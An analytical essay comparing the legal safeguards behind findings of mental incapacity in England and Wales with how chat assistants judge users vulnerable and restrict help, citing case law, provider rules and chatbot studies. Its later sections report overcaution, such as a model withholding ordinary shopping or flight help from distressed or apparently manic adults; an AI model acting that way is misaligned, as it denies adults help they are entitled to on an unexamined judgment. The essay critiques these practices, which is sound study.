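# Procedural Safeguards Behind Findings of Incapacity and Their Absence in Chat Assistants

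## What a finding of incapacity is and what it permits

A finding of incapacity is a conclusion by a clinician, another responsible person or a court that someone cannot make a particular decision at the time it has to be made. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets the test. After such a finding, other people may make the decision for the person and, within limits, carry it out over the person's objection.

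In a 2026 case, a 59-year-old man with a large tumour of the pituitary gland and a diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia, whom the court called CG, consistently refused eye surgery. He believed that he had no tumour and that new glasses would cure him. The hospital went to the Court of Protection, which decides disputes about capacity and makes decisions for people who lack it, because its plan involved so much restraint. According to *Responding appropriately to the physical health needs of those with mental health* (2026), a case comment on the specialist legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy, CG's fixed belief meant that he lacked capacity to decide about the operation, and Mrs Justice Theis permitted the surgery, with restraint before and after.

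Suppose an adult asks a chat assistant an ordinary question about a medicine, and because her earlier messages suggest she might be ill, it gives her a helpline number instead of an answer. No doctor has examined her, nobody has checked whether she can decide for herself, and no judge will review the decision. An unanswered question is far less serious than an operation under restraint, but in both cases someone else's conclusion about a person's state of mind has overridden a choice that would normally be theirs.

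### The principles and the test

Section 1 of the Act contains five principles, which Lord Stephens took one by one in the UK Supreme Court's *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), the leading judgment on the test. In plain words:

1. A person has capacity unless someone establishes the contrary. This is the presumption of capacity.
2. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them decide have failed.
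3. An unwise decision is not enough to show that a person cannot decide.
4. Anything that others do or decide for a person who lacks capacity must be in that person's best interests.
5. Before acting, they must consider whether a less restrictive course would achieve the purpose as well.

The first three principles control how anyone reaches a finding of incapacity, and the last two control what they may do with it. Whoever asserts incapacity must prove it on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. Under the second principle, a challenge to someone's capacity fails if the challenger cannot show that the practicable steps were taken first.

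The test in sections 2 and 3 has two parts. The first is whether the person can make the particular decision. They are unable to if they cannot do one or more of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in reaching the decision, or communicate the decision by any means. If they are unable to decide, the second part is whether the cause is an impairment or disturbance, lasting or temporary, in the way their mind or brain works. The threshold for ability is deliberately low. Someone who can follow an explanation in simple language or pictures understands the information, and someone who holds it only briefly may still retain it for long enough.

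The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of choosing either way, or of not choosing. In *JB*, these included consequences for other people. JB was a 38-year-old autistic man who wanted sexual relations with women. He understood the mechanics and the health risks, but not that a partner must consent and can withdraw consent. The Supreme Court held that, to have capacity, he needed to be able to understand and weigh the requirement for consent. Lord Stephens added that an assessor may not demand a more refined analysis than people with full capacity typically bring to the same choice.

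The second question matters because people fail to weigh information for many reasons. In a later case, the charity Mind argued that someone might lack insight into their condition because of their education, command of the language, unfamiliarity with medicine or poor support, rather than an impairment. An inability not caused by an impairment does not meet the statutory test.

### Why ability comes before diagnosis

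Before Parliament passed the Act, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered three approaches to capacity. Under the "status" approach, belonging to a category, such as an age group or a diagnosis, decides whether a person has capacity. The "outcome" approach looks at what the person chose and treats a choice that conflicts with the assessor's values as incompetent. The "function" approach looks at how the person reaches the decision. Parliament broadly adopted this approach. Section 2 expressly rules out a finding based merely on someone's age, appearance or condition, or on behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions.

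Asking about ability first keeps assessors from returning to the status approach. An assessor who begins with a diagnosis of brain injury will tend to read each odd answer as a symptom. In the Court of Protection's *CT (Capacity), Re* (2025), a judge made this mistake in a hard case. CT was a man in his fifties who had epilepsy and a childhood head injury and had lived on the street for long periods. The question was whether he could decide to stay in hospital or leave. Of the nine assessments and statements in evidence, five concluded that he lacked capacity and three that he had it. The other was a joint assessment in which two doctors disagreed with a social work manager.

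The first judge held that the information CT had to weigh included the fact that he had mental impairments that affected his decisions, and then found that CT could not weigh it. On appeal Mrs Justice Theis called this "a circular approach". If a man must appreciate his own impairment to pass the first question, and his impairment is the reason he does not appreciate it, then the diagnosis settles both questions and nobody examines how he decides. Theis allowed the appeal because the judge had not properly tested whether CT lacked capacity, and she sent the case back without finding that he had it.

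CG's case differs from CT's, although both men denied being ill. CG's belief concerned the tumour that the surgery was meant to treat, whereas CT's supposed lack of insight concerned his own mind in general. However, the Court of Appeal held in 2024, in a passage that Theis quoted in CT's case, that a patient who rejects a verifiable medical consensus "may" be unable to understand or weigh it, and that a judge who treats disbelief as decisive makes an error of law.

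### One decision, at one time

A finding of incapacity covers only the decision it states. The UK Government's 2022 draft revision of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Code of Practice* gives the example of someone who can choose what to wear or eat but cannot manage complex financial matters. The same person may be unable to make a decision while drunk or under an anaesthetic but able to make it the next day. A general verdict that somebody "lacks capacity" therefore has no meaning under the Act unless it specifies the decision and the time.

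CT's own account shows how quickly a finding can become outdated. In the spring he wanted to leave hospital and go back to the street. Later he told an assessor, "I can't do that. I can't do anything without help." The social workers who assessed him more recently took this change into account and found that he had capacity. One of the errors Theis identified was that the first judge had not explained why those later assessments were wrong.

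The rule about unwise choices follows from the function approach. If a bad choice proved incapacity, only people who agreed with their assessor would have the right to decide. Lord Stephens added that people who live with the consequences of their mistakes can learn from them and become more independent. Under the Act, people must not be found incapable "merely" because they make an unwise decision, but the case law that Theis summarised goes further and treats the outcome of the decision as irrelevant to capacity. She also warned assessors about the "protection imperative", the pull professionals feel towards finding incapacity because the person would then be safer, and about "pathologising disagreements", or treating a difference of opinion as a symptom.

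### What the finding permits

Most decisions that follow a finding never reach a court. A legal defence covers carers who help a person wash and dress, and doctors who treat them, if they reasonably believe that the person lacks capacity. Larger decisions may fall to an attorney the person chose in advance under a lasting power of attorney, or to a deputy the Court of Protection appoints. The court can also make the decision itself. A few decisions, including consent to sexual relations, can't be made on another person's behalf, so a finding of incapacity would mean that JB could not have sexual relations at all.

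Whoever decides for a person who lacks capacity must act in that person's best interests. This inquiry is separate from the assessment of capacity and gives weight to the person's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values as well as to medical need. In *St George's University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v ZT & Anor*, a gynaecologist and a psychiatrist concluded in April 2025 that a woman lacked capacity to decide about treatment for abnormal cells. Clinicians settled on a preferred operation in July, and a meeting with her family in August considered whether it was in her best interests. Clinical judgment does not replace a best-interests analysis, which the Court of Appeal held in 2026 must come before every treatment decision for an adult who lacks capacity (New Law Journal, *Court of Appeal rules on clinical decisions & mental capacity*, 2026). The law is less settled when doctors regard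 a treatment as clinically inappropriate and the family disagrees. Evangelicals Now's *Court questions* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court is to decide whether an NHS commissioning body then has a duty to take the dispute to the Court of Protection.

A finding of incapacity does not oblige anyone to override the person's wishes. Michael Cook, the editor of the bioethics site BioEdge, describes a case in which Mrs Justice Roberts concluded that force-feeding a patient with anorexia was not in the patient's best interests. *Determining and Recording Best Interests* (2020), a guidance note by a group of barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, explains that restraint must not only be in the person's best interests but also be necessary and proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of the harm.

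Some arrangements go further and confine the person. A deprivation of liberty is confinement serious enough to fall under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires legal authorisation and access to a court. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled on 2 June 2026 that the "acid test" courts had used to identify a deprivation of liberty since the *Cheshire West* case was wrong. The court also held that a person who lacks capacity to decide about their care can still give a kind of consent that takes the arrangement outside Article 5.

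Judges now weigh the purpose of the restrictions, the setting, the person's objections and the effect on them. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI* (2026) describes an early application of this approach to a 17-year-old with a severe learning disability who needed a caesarean section. The judge, Victoria Butler-Cole KC, distinguished brief sedation to spare the girl distress in an unfamiliar hospital from sedation to overcome a strong objection to the operation. The latter might well have amounted to a deprivation of liberty. A person's objection therefore still carries legal weight after a finding of incapacity, but it no longer decides the matter.

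A refusal by an adult with capacity does decide the matter. In the passage Cook quotes, Roberts described the right to refuse even life-saving treatment as absolute, whether the reasons are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". So much procedure surrounds a finding of incapacity because it removes the person's power to decide based on someone else's assessment of their mind, and that assessment may be mistaken.

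Five safeguards provide most of the protection against wrong findings. Collateral history is information from records, relatives, carers or observed conduct that an assessor can use to check the person's own account. A written record sets out the decision in question, the evidence and the reasoning, so that others can find mistakes. A second opinion is a separate assessment by someone who did not make the first finding. Court review allows a judge to hear the other side and overturn the finding. Accountability means that people who make or act on a finding carelessly may have to answer for it to a court, an employer or a professional regulator.

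### Restricting judgments by chat assistants

A restricting judgment is a conclusion by a chat assistant, or by its provider, that a user seems too vulnerable for the ordinary service, followed by a limit on that service. An assistant makes such a judgment if it answers most adults' questions about sleeping pills but declines to answer one user's because her messages suggest depression. Refusing to give anyone instructions for making a nerve agent doesn't count, because it involves no conclusion about a particular user. The conclusion usually rests only on signs in the conversation.

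The limit can take several forms, here from mildest to gravest:

1. A cautious answer, which leaves out detail or adds warnings that another user would not get.
2. A redirection to a helpline, in place of some or all of the answer.
3. A refusal.
4. A change of model, in which the provider moves the conversation to a model with tighter limits.
5. A restricted account, where the limits carry over into later conversations.
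6. A message to a third party, such as a parent, an emergency contact or the police.
7. A suspension, which ends the user's access altogether.

The order of the last two is debatable, because a provider can lift a suspension but cannot take back what it has told a parent or a police officer. The mildest form, a thinner answer, raises a difficulty that a visible refusal does not, because the user may never learn that there was a fuller answer.

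English law already has a way to restrict an adult's internet use. JB's care plan limited his access to the internet and social media, and the local authority and his lawyers had agreed that he lacked capacity to make decisions about using them. That conclusion concerned a stated decision, and JB was represented in the proceedings. An assistant that withholds an answer because a user mentions a diagnosis is closer to the status approach, and one that withholds it because the user's plan seems foolish is closer to the outcome approach.

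A finding of incapacity can also help a person get the care that others get. Theis approved CG's surgery partly because he should be "placed in no worse position due to his lack of capacity" than anyone else who needed it. Mental Capacity Law and Policy contrasts her remark with many cases in which a patient had a mental health condition and clinicians "froze" and did not pursue standard care, sometimes with fatal results. A chat assistant's restricting judgment has the opposite effect, because it withholds something that other users get. That may be exactly right for a person in crisis who is asking about ways to die, but a person with bipolar disorder who wants to understand a new prescription loses the help she came for.

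## How a chat assistant judges a user vulnerable and restricts its help

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, includes an example in which a user says they have lost their job and can't pay the rent, then asks where to buy a rope. OpenAI wants the model to express concern and suggest a crisis helpline. If the model offers sympathy and then names hardware stores and Amazon, its reply violates the rules.

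Most people would probably side with OpenAI here, but the person hasn't mentioned suicide and may just have to move out and want to tie a mattress to the roof of a car. The assistant has judged the person's state of mind from two short sentences and responded with a helpline number.

### From a message to a limit

A chat assistant first responds to signals in the text. Some are explicit, such as a user's statement that they might kill themselves. OpenAI also wants its models to respond to indirect signals, such as a remark that everyone would be better off without the user, or an ambiguous request alongside details of distress. Other signals suggest illness, such as a belief that newsreaders can hear the user's thoughts. Signals can also build up slowly. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), ChatGPT now interprets an ordinary-looking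 request in light of earlier distress, including in a previous conversation.

Often the model that writes the reply judges the signals as part of composing the answer, so the judgment may never exist as a separate conclusion. OpenAI has trained its models, with clinicians' advice, to notice warning signs. Alternatively, another model or classifier reads the conversation and produces a vulnerability flag, which makes the rest of the system treat the user differently. OpenAI also uses separate monitors of this kind. One supports Trusted Contact, an opt-in feature through which human reviewers may alert a person the user has chosen (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

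The threshold is the amount of evidence it takes to change the response. A classifier's threshold is usually a number, and the system flags any conversation that scores above it. When a model follows written rules, the threshold is described in words. OpenAI tells its models to switch to a safety-oriented reply when the context "strongly suggests a credible risk" to the user's safety or life, and the model has to judge how much evidence meets that description.

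When ChatGPT judges a user vulnerable, it may respond mildly, by leaving out harmful details, trying to calm the conversation or steering towards something safer. Under OpenAI's general method, which it calls "safe completion", the model refuses the unsafe part of a request and answers the rest cautiously where it can.

A chat assistant's judgment that a user is vulnerable can also affect later conversations. OpenAI uses a model trained for safety reasoning to write "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns, at present about suicide, self-harm or harm to other people. Clinicians advised on when to write a note and how long it should be considered relevant. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34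 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying because a mistaken note can affect how ChatGPT responds in a later conversation, even if the user has said nothing alarming there.

### What OpenAI tells its models about adults

OpenAI's rules start from something close to the presumption of capacity. Models should maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible, assume good intentions, and refuse requests only when the rules require it. A user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should get one without a preamble on ethics. If a user asks whether to leave a partner, the model should help them think rather than decide for them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives respect for human autonomy as a reason for making models follow instructions in a fixed order of priority rather than pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative.

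A rule against encouraging self-harm, delusions or mania overrides the presumption. This rule has "root" authority, the highest of five levels, so neither the user nor a business that builds on the model can switch it off. A user can still add facts that change how her question appears, such as explaining that the rope is for a boat. But she can't waive the protection by saying that she understands and accepts the risk, whereas a hospital patient with capacity can refuse even life-saving treatment.

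The hardest example for anyone who cares about autonomy is a user who hasn't slept for two nights, feels incredible and close to universal truths, and asks for the cheapest direct flight to Iceland the next day, to see the Northern Lights and "connect the final dots". OpenAI's approved reply lists no flights and suggests resting and talking to a mental-health professional or someone the user trusts. OpenAI labels what the user describes "prominent signs of mania", and people in a manic episode can do themselves serious financial and personal damage, so there is some reason for the caution.

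A capacity assessor would have to ask what the trip costs, what would happen at work if the user disappeared, and whether the user can weigh these things. The approved reply includes none of these questions. It relies on the user's lack of sleep and the thought that they "might be making a big decision impulsively". Under the Mental Capacity Act, neither a sign of illness nor a rash choice is enough to establish incapacity. Withholding a flight search is a minor restriction, since the user can search elsewhere.

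OpenAI's rules on delusions are more graduated, with the response depending on evidence of distress as well as the strange belief. If a user only remarks that newscasters can read their thoughts, the model should explore the idea gently, for instance by asking about times when the newscasters did not mention what the user was thinking. If the user is also stressed and asks for help listing the reasons they are being targeted, the model should decline to supply reasons, explain that such experiences can be a symptom of stress, and suggest seeing a clinician.

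In mental-health conversations generally, models should not offer diagnoses, and they should never change the subject or quit. This is hard to reconcile with the Iceland example. A model that withholds help with the flights because the user looks manic is acting on something very like a diagnosis, even if it never uses the word "mania".

OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow these rules, which it has revised since October 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 and August 2026 updates mainly concerned teenagers, but the August update also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which may bear on delusions.

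### Moving the conversation to another model

A provider can also have a different model reply. In 2025 OpenAI did this with a router, a component that chooses which model answers each message. The router sent sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, and reported that it now handled these messages as well as GPT-5 Thinking. From then on, the router sent messages showing distress to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or had left the choice to ChatGPT.

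A user who had picked GPT-4o, an older model, could get an answer from a different model because of how her messages sounded. OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked". This is weak notice, because only users who already suspect a switch will think to ask.

The switch may not have been a restriction for many users, since OpenAI's evidence suggests they got better help. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious mental-health situations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. The router therefore probably improved the help given to people in crisis, although the clinicians agreed with one another about whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. A user who was grieving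 but in no danger, and who liked the older model's manner, could still fairly object that OpenAI had overruled her choice based on a judgment she never saw.

OpenAI removed that choice on 13 February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT. In its release notes up to August 2026, the company neither announced an end to routing nor committed to telling users about it without being asked. The May 2026 updates rely more on the answering model's reading of the conversation, aided by the safety summaries.

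### What the models do in tests

Written rules show how a provider wants its models to behave. Researchers test how the models actually behave by sending them scripted or simulated conversations, usually through the interface that software developers use. That interface leaves out any extra instructions and filters in the consumer apps, so the results describe the models more reliably than the apps.

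*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. A scripted user opened each conversation by expressing a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide or an intent to act. The user declined outside help whenever the chatbot recommended it, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

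Every conversation included a referral, nearly always in the first reply. California law has required such referrals from companion chatbots since January 2026. The chatbots differed in how long they kept recommending help after the first refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals out of ten, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five product lines with two versions to compare, the newer version stopped sooner.

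It is hard to say whether a chatbot should repeat a referral that the user has refused or drop it. Dropping it may respect the user's choice or neglect a person in danger. The Claude models, for example, rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Nepal and colleagues find it hard to justify dropping the subject after one refusal, since people in crisis often turn help down at first. They were not satisfied with mere repetition either. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2% included a question about what was stopping the user from seeking it. Chatbots that stopped referring sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support.

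Under the Act, the force of a refusal depends on whether the person can make the decision, but in these conversations it depended mostly on which chatbot the person was using. The chatbots persisted through an average of only 1.26 more refusals when the person stated an intent to act than when the person expressed a passive wish to be dead. Stated intent had a much larger effect after the change of subject, when it made the odds that a chatbot would return to the referral about ten times as high.

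Those conversations concerned suicide, where some caution is uncontroversial. *Adaptive Capitulation* (Lee, 2026) examines requests that are lawful and fairly ordinary. The scripted user is thirty, has had a hard day that "felt like dying", and feels that everyone treats them as past their prime. They ask for a luxury item that will impress people, for places to meet someone famous, or for ways to lose weight, possibly with appetite suppressants and cosmetic surgery. Lee put each of the three requests to each model (Claude 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.1) 100 times, for 900 sessions in all.

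All three models told the user, in 93% to 96% of sessions on average, that the thing they wanted would not solve the underlying problem. GPT still helped with the request or endorsed it as a route to status in 91% of sessions, Grok in 99%, and Claude in none. When asked about the handbag, Claude gave no shopping advice and asked the user an average of four questions in a single reply.

Lee regards both patterns as failures. Models that sympathise and then help with the purchase may reinforce the user's belief that a bag will cure the distress. A model that withholds the advice lets down people who are, in Lee's words, "struggling but still entitled to information". Lee recommends an answer that includes one short prompt to think about the distress differently but does not contest what the user wants. This partly resembles the Act's preference for the less restrictive course.

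Lee ran the models at their least random setting, so a hundred sessions largely repeat one answer, and the experiment is closer to three test questions per model than to three hundred. Every session also included the distress. Lee had no comparison sessions in which a cheerful user asked for the same handbag, so we can't tell how much of Claude's reluctance came from the user's apparent vulnerability. Lee reads the wish for a bag as displaced distress, which may be right, but thirty-year-olds sometimes want a nice bag for its own sake. Mrs Justice Theis's warning to capacity assessors about treating disagreement as a symptom seems relevant here.

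Models also miss people who are at risk, even when told that the user belongs to a vulnerable group. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and simulated teenagers. In some, an instruction gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence. The instruction lowered the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. But when a teenager hinted at suicide, the chatbots failed to respond properly 52% of the time, with or without the instruction.

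### Risk is not incapacity

OpenAI's monitoring covers suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance on the model. Even perfect detection of these would not identify incapacity, because they are signs that a person is suffering or may come to harm, and they do not show whether the person can make a particular decision.

Risk and incapacity can each occur without the other. A woman with suicidal thoughts who asks how to appeal against a benefits decision is at risk, but she may understand the appeal process as well as anyone. CG, who refused surgery because he believed he had no tumour, lacked capacity to decide about the operation. If he had asked a chat assistant where to get new glasses, nothing in the question would have suggested danger or distress.

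A finding of incapacity also applies to one decision, whereas a vulnerability flag applies to a conversation or an account. The flag does not show which decision the person cannot make, so the provider has to guess which requests it should affect.

Caution may be justified even when a person has capacity. In English law, for example, the Mental Health Act 1983 allows the detention of some people with capacity whose mental disorder puts them or others at risk. But that power has its own criteria and procedure, and those who use it don't present a finding of risk as a finding of incapacity.

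### How often a flag would be right

The people these systems look for are a small share of users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of an emergency involving psychosis or mania. Some people fall into both groups. ChatGPT has so many users, though, that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with it, according to an estimate based on OpenAI's data in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026).

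Anthropic, which makes Claude, has looked for a broader category. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found signs of severe user vulnerability in about one in 300. This figure counts conversations, not people, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's. Even so, both companies are looking for something that most users don't have.

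This makes false flags hard to avoid, even with an accurate detector. Suppose that 0.15% of a million users, or 1,500 people, are at risk. Suppose also that the detector flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and does not flag 99% of everyone else (its specificity). These accuracy figures are illustrative and do not come from any provider.

The detector flags 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk and misses 150. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. Altogether 11,335 people get a flag, and only 1,350 of them, about 12%, are at risk. In general:

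Share of flags that are right = (p × sensitivity) ÷ [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

Here p is the proportion of users who are at risk. If p falls to 0.07%, OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania, about 6% of the users the same detector flags are at risk. OpenAI gives the example of a rare disease, for which a highly accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company accepts some false positives to catch enough of the real cases.

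The lower a provider sets the threshold, the more users it flags, both those at risk and those who are fine. The table uses the same million users and made-up but plausible accuracy figures.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags | False flags | People at risk missed | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 98% | 95% | 1,470 | 49,925 | 30 | 3% |
| Low | 90% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 150 | 12% |
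| High | 70% | 99.9% | 1,050 | 999 | 450 | 51% |
| Very high | 40% | 99.99% | 600 | 100 | 900 | 86% |

OpenAI's real detectors may well be more specific than the one in the worked example, which would flag about 1.1% of users. That is more than seven times the 0.15% OpenAI reported, so OpenAI's estimate cannot be a simple count of flags from such a detector. OpenAI also warns that because these signs are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the totals considerably.

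How often a detector's flags are correct depends on the setting as much as on the detector. In a support service for people who had recently attempted suicide, 5% of users might be at risk in a given week. About 83% of the users flagged by the detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would then be at risk. A general-purpose assistant doesn't start with such a high-risk group. It could try to select one by looking only at users who mention losing a job or a partner, but if the detector already relies on those remarks, this would count the same evidence twice.

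Published tests provide little information about users who are wrongly flagged. In May 2026, OpenAI reported a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, measured on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. It also checked whether the safety summaries made everyday chats worse, and users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without them. But if a system wrongly flags 1% of users, the average preference would barely change even if every one of them got a worse answer.

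A low share of correct flags may be acceptable if the assistant only adds a helpline number beneath a full answer. It is harder to defend if the assistant withholds the answer, and harder still if it messages the user's family. A court may find incapacity only if it is more likely than not, and only at the two higher thresholds in the table is a flagged user even more likely than not to be at risk. The first of those thresholds misses 450 of the 1,500 people the system is meant to protect.

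## Collateral history and the written record

A chat assistant can go from a warning sign to a limited answer within a single reply. A capacity assessor first needs a legitimate reason to doubt the person's ability. She then has to tell the person about the assessment, give them the information the decision depends on, help them use it, check their account against other evidence, reach a conclusion and write it down. Judges have criticized both assessors and other judges at almost every one of these steps, and their criticisms show what each step is for.

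### A reason to doubt

Anyone may question whether a person has capacity, even though the law presumes it. An employment tribunal got this wrong in the case that led to *Royal Bank of Scotland PLC v AB* (2020). AB, a former bank employee who had won a discrimination claim, was seeking more than £10.5 million, mostly for round-the-clock care. On the second day of the compensation hearing, she entered the room, did not appear to recognise her barrister and answered his simple questions with "sounds and grunts". The bank asked for an assessment of her capacity to conduct the litigation. The tribunal refused because her lawyers were content to carry on, neither psychiatrist in the case had said she lacked capacity, and the law presumed she had it.

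On appeal, Mr Justice Swift pointed out that neither psychiatrist had had a chance to examine AB since that afternoon. The tribunal had created a "Catch-22", in which only expert evidence of incapacity could justify the assessment that might produce such evidence. It should have asked whether there was good cause for concern, and there plainly was. A litigant who can't instruct her lawyers is in effect unrepresented, so assuming that she has capacity does nothing to support her autonomy.

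Swift thought that unreasonable or vexatious conduct alone would rarely give a tribunal good cause for concern about a litigant's capacity. He also endorsed an earlier warning that people may use arguments about capacity unscrupulously, which matters when the request comes from the other side, as it did here. Karim and Hurst, in *Presumption of capacity*, similarly conclude from a 2025 Court of Protection case, *Macpherson v Sunderland City Council*, that strong views and uncooperative behaviour, including a refusal to take part in an assessment, do not amount to incapacity.

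A House of Lords committee, quoted in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *When not to presume upon a presumption*, reported in 2014 that care staff sometimes used the presumption of capacity to justify doing nothing for adults at risk. Often the staff had misunderstood the presumption, but the committee also saw evidence of deliberate misuse.

### Telling the person and giving them the facts

In 2017 the London Borough of Wandsworth wanted a boy known as J to stay in the residential unit where he had lived for nearly two years. J was about to turn 18 and wanted to go home to his mother, who was said to have raised her sons in extreme isolation. The assessors concluded that "lack of insight" and "inflexibility of thought" left him without capacity to decide where to live.

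The assessors' form asked whether they had explained the purpose of the assessment to J. They answered "Yes", adding that J was aware of the situation and that the topic had come up many times. Mr Justice Hayden did not believe that anyone had explained it. In the extracts in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Inherently problematic capacity thresholds the inherent jurisdiction and autonomy*, he says that explaining the purpose and extent of an assessment is a prerequisite, and that failing to do so is "probably fatal to any conclusion".

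Someone who thinks he is just having another chat with a social worker has no reason to put his best case, correct a wrong impression or ask for help. Hayden also suspected that the assessors had started from a view of where J ought to live and worked backwards. A person who knows what is at stake is better able to notice this and object.

The ruling made little practical difference for J. Hayden held that the evidence had not rebutted the presumption, even for an interim order. He then used the High Court's inherent jurisdiction, a residual power to protect vulnerable adults, to forbid J to live at his mother's home until someone had assessed him properly. Mental Capacity Law and Policy objected that an interim order under the Act would have achieved essentially the same thing, and argued that Hayden had set the bar for such orders too high. He wanted a well-reasoned assessment that conveyed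 the person's own voice, but nobody can produce one when relatives keep social workers away from the person, however worrying the other evidence is.

Once the person knows about the assessment, the assessor has to explain the facts that bear on the decision. On behalf of CT, the man who had lived on the street, the Official Solicitor complained that the first judge had counted CT's mental impairments as relevant information although nobody had told him they were relevant or helped him understand this. In the Court of Protection, Mrs Justice Theis gave guidance that assessors must share the relevant information and that the person does not have to work it out for himself.

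In *North Bristol NHS Trust v R* (2023), Mr Justice MacDonald showed how to identify the information a patient needs to understand. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *A capacity masterclass from MacDonald J* sets out the case at length. R was a pregnant prisoner whose baby had stopped growing properly, and her doctors considered a caesarean section the only safe course. MacDonald listed what anyone in her position would ask, including why the doctors wanted to operate, what the alternatives were, what the operation would involve, whether it was safe for her and the baby, how long recovery would take, and what would happen if she refused. R needed only a broad understanding of the answers.

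Before that, MacDonald had to settle what decision R faced. The Official Solicitor had framed it as a choice between natural birth, induction and a caesarean. MacDonald narrowed it to whether to have the caesarean, since that was the only clinically safe course her doctors could offer. R still had to weigh the risks of waiting for labour.

The assessor must then help the person as far as practicable, perhaps with pictures, a quieter room or a second visit on a better day. Hayden wanted J's powers of reasoning to have "the most propitious opportunity to assert themselves". An assessment done when someone is tired, frightened or halfway through a methadone dose change mostly measures the effects of those circumstances.

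### What an interview can miss

An assessor who does all this well can still be wrong if she has only talked to the person. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* (2022), a scoping review, describes an accountant known as EVR who had surgery that removed tissue from both sides of his frontal cortex. His IQ was still over 130, and he scored well on tests such as verbal fluency. But he could no longer do his job adequately, and fairly simple tasks took him hours.

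Some people with frontal lobe damage reason well in an interview and then can't act on their own reasoning, a pattern called the frontal lobe paradox. This may be because an interview or test has clear rules and a defined task, whereas at home nobody tells the person what to do or when to start.

This is dangerous for capacity assessment because people usually decline care by talking. In *Frontal lobe paradox where people have brain damage but don't know it*, published in The Conversation, neuroscientist Gilbert and neuropsychologist George describe a woman who in reality could not make her own meals or remember her lifesaving medication, and who died at home soon afterwards. They write that social workers and care managers in England and Wales tend to rely on a short face-to-face interview, and that many have little or no training in brain injury.

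Several of the general hospital psychiatrists interviewed for *Difficult Capacity Cases*, a study across three jurisdictions, described people who could "talk a good game" but not follow through, typically patients with alcohol-related brain damage who were refusing care. They advised finding out how the person manages in real life and raising it with them at interview, often more than once. Suppose a man says he cooks every day, but his daughter says the cooker has been disconnected since March. When asked about this, he might explain that he uses a microwave, or he might carry on as if it hadn't been mentioned. Either response is informative, and asking gives him the chance to correct his daughter if she is mistaken.

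The psychiatrists also compared people's present decisions with their past ones. A meticulous patient with Huntington's disease who became reckless about fire safety at home had probably lost an ability. It was harder to tell whether someone who had always been impulsive had lost one.

Psychologists have suggested making such checks routine. *Navigating the “frontal lobe paradox”* (Elkana, 2024) proposes adding real-life tasks to neuropsychological testing. In the British Psychological Society's *Representatives of the Division of Neuropsychology*, neuropsychologists asked for capacity assessments to include occupational therapists' results and the views of people who know the person well.

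Research on the frontal lobe paradox is thinner than its sometimes confident tone suggests. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* found little recent work, no clear account of which disorders the term covers, and articles that cited position pieces as if they were evidence. Gilbert and George think the condition is more common than most people imagine, but admit that nobody knows its exact prevalence.

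The paradox justifies checking what a person with a brain injury says against what they do, but not disregarding what they say. Many people with intact frontal lobes also say they will cook and then order a takeaway. Failing to follow through therefore does not prove incapacity, and the assessor still has to apply the legal test.

Interviews can also mislead in the other direction, when an odd manner hides sound reasoning. J told his solicitor that home meant freedom, though "not in the sense of being allowed out", since he didn't want to go out. He described education as indoctrination by the state. Hayden could not tell whether remarks like these showed a lack of capacity or were merely illogical or unreasonable. The remarks are strange for a 17-year-old, but a preference for solitude over company that feels forced is not hard to understand.

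CT's records listed suspected antisocial personality disorder, cognitive impairment and polysubstance dependency, and he was refusing care he badly needed. Yet he told an independent social worker that his body would no longer let him get around and fend for himself on the street. An assessor who considered only his history or how he came across could easily have missed how well he understood his physical limits.

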